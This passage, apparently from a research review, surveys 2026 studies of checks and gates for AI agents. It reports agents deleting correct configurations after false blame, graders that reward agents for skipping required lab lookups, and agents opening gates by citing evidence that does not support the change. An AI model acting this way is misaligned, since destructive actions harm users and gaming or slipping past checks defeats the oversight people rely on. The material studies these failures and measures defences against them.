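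A fixed order can also be wrong for a particular customer. One rule put requests for a higher credit limit before disputes, because the bank will not raise the limit while a dispute is open. A customer who already has an open dispute needs the opposite order. The study did not test the parts of the design separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall in success.

The agents that followed fixed procedures in the cloud drills had a similar weakness. A gate on writes avoids it by requiring a check before any write and leaving the rest of the work to the model.

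### Agents that damage correct work when blamed

An agent can also get a wrong diagnosis from someone else. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that was already correct, or had them complete it correctly, and then falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The agents could not reach the systems that would show whether the work was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

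In one of the 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for an error. The setting has been approved, and no replacement certificate is available. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the setting for secure connections but deleted it anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to investigate. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 secure connections, all of which succeed with the setting and fail without it.

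Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues then tried three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

- An instruction told the agent to present new evidence, which it could check in its workspace, before undoing or deleting verified work.
- A gate held back irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request a second time.
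- A second version of the gate switched on only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting blame or ignoring evidence.

| | Accepted the false blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Instruction to demand evidence | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

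The instruction was better than the gate on irreversible actions at stopping agents from accepting the false diagnosis, but the gate prevented slightly more damage. This is plausible because the instruction applies while the agent is still judging the accusation, and the gate applies only when the agent tries to act. However, the difference in damage is about one percentage point and may be due to chance. The instruction alone prevented more than two-thirds of the damage.

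Neither gate prevented all of it. One possible reason is that an agent could open the gate by citing evidence, and the evidence it cited may not have supported the change.

Every accusation in this test was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore do not show how often these protections would block a needed repair, which means they measure the harm averted in the earlier formula for the value of a check but not the benefit lost.

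### A skipped check behind a correct result

Developers who train or test agents to check first also need to detect when an agent has not checked. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, examined this with agents that work with simulated patient records. Ghafouri made 416 copies of correct runs, each with one planted error. In 38 of them, Ghafouri removed the agent's lookup of a required laboratory result but left the order that depended on it unchanged.

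The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. It compared the agent's answers and orders with the correct ones, and in these runs they matched.

A program that checked each step against written rules caught all 38 skipped checks. It caught only 71% of all errors, partly because it could not recognise an order with the wrong medical code. A majority vote of six language models caught 87%, including 36 of the 38 skipped checks and every wrong code, but missed most of the cases in which the agent misreported a value. The rules and the vote together caught 97%, without using the benchmark's reference answers.

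The models needed a record of what the agent had done. When given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish correct runs from runs whose error left the answer unchanged.

False alarms would limit how useful such a grader is. If only 1% of runs contained an error, about 25% of the best model's warnings would be right, even with the full record. We can't tell from the study how often the written rules reject good work, because every correct run Ghafouri used had already passed them.

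A missing check is especially hard to detect when the right decision is to do nothing. Suppose an agent must order magnesium if a patient's level is low, but the level is normal. An agent that looks up the level will order nothing, and so will an agent that never looks. A grader that examines only the orders will pass both. Ghafouri found nine runs, among 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had passed, in which the agent was right to order nothing but had not retrieved the laboratory result. Training with that grader would reward agents for skipping the check whenever the patient turned out not to need the drug.

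Until the agent has retrieved the result, the software has to reject the conclusion that no order is needed. A rule that only blocks orders would not catch the omission, because the agent never tries to place an order.

### Deciding in advance what evidence is enough

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent draw a conclusion only when the required checks justify it. The system fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot relax the requirements after a check fails.

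In their example, a company will investigate a report of a software vulnerability if the report has a description and either a link to a published security advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. If the agent finds that nobody has reviewed the advisory, it cannot accept the report on the basis of the rating and advisory, but it can still look for a link. A separate program records each result and rejects any conclusion that the results do not justify. Cloud-OpsBench's evidence closure score applies a similar standard, but only after the agent has answered.

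Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks made from public records. An agent that could see the requirements and its own results, but had no gate, reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of tasks. In 67 cases it did so even though every permitted combination already included a failed check. With PRIME, the rate of unjustified conclusions was zero. The design guarantees this because the gate applies the same requirements that determine which conclusions count as justified.

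Refusing unjustified conclusions also lowered the agent's score for justified ones from 38.0 to 30.1, out of a possible 59.2, because the agent often settled for a weaker conclusion without making further checks. When PRIME also showed the agent which checks could still support a stronger conclusion, the score rose to 45.5. When the program ran the remaining checks itself, the score reached 59.2. An agent may therefore need directions to the next check as well as a refusal.

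### Results that an agent fetches but does not understand

In those tests, a program could read each result directly from a record. Khosravi and Huo also tried 240 tasks in which a language model had to interpret some of the evidence from text. PRIME reported wrong conclusions in 4.6% of these tasks, about the same as the 4.2% for the agent without a gate. The gate could confirm that a judgment was on record but not that it was correct. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced PRIME's rate to 0.8%.

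This limitation could matter more in diagnosis. The agents that diagnosed simulated organisms usually ran an experiment that could rule out a rival cause when one was available, but most of their diagnoses were still wrong. A gate that required such an experiment would have let those diagnoses through.

A stricter rule can depend on the result of the check as well as on whether the check was made. For example, it could allow an order for magnesium only if the patient's magnesium level is below a set threshold, or allow engineers to add servers only if the cache is working. Such a rule can stop a wrong action even if the agent misinterprets the result. But someone has to specify in advance which results permit which actions, and to do that they need to know about the other cause that looks like the familiar one.

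The playbooks of SDO, the agent that stores its own repairs, already include a check to make before each repair, and a gate could enforce it. The gate would cover only the faults that SDO has encountered. At Knight Capital, comparing the code on all eight servers before the rollback would have revealed the server that the technician missed, but nobody had thought to require that comparison.

A gate also enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a sound one. Khosravi and Huo had a language model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into requirements for PRIME. The model left out the deadline extensions that some trials can get by filing a certification. On 1,999 real trial registrations, the program reached 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 of which involved such a certification.

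### Delay, cost and wrongly blocked actions

Some checks take almost no time. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines an agent's typed commands before the computer runs them. The program typically took 2.55 milliseconds per command and caught 95.8% of invalid commands, but it also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. When it stopped judging one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. However, the program tests only whether a command is valid as written, so a valid command to restart a service would pass even if the fault were somewhere else.

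Checking whether an action is appropriate usually costs more than acting without a check. The gated agent at the simulated bank cost about 1.3 cents more per task than the ungated one, which wrote too early in 4.3% of tasks. The bank would therefore pay about 31 cents for each task in which the gate prevented an early write. Changing an account for someone who is not its owner could easily do more than 31 cents' worth of harm.

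The gate itself may cost less than this. Lim and colleagues attribute the extra cost to longer conversations. But the ungated agent wrote too early in few tasks, so longer conversations in those tasks alone are unlikely to explain why the average cost more than doubled.

During an outage, delay can matter far more than the price of running the model. At Knight Capital, a rule requiring a check first should therefore have applied to risky actions, such as removing the new code, but not to disconnecting the system from the market.

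A gate also requires the check in the many cases where the familiar remedy is right. By the earlier calculation, a gate that is worthwhile for one group of faults can be wasteful for another where the usual cause is more likely.

Letting a person override the gate can reduce these drawbacks. Mao and colleagues let a user do so by confirming an irreversible action a second time. But if the same user made the false accusation, the override removes the protection.
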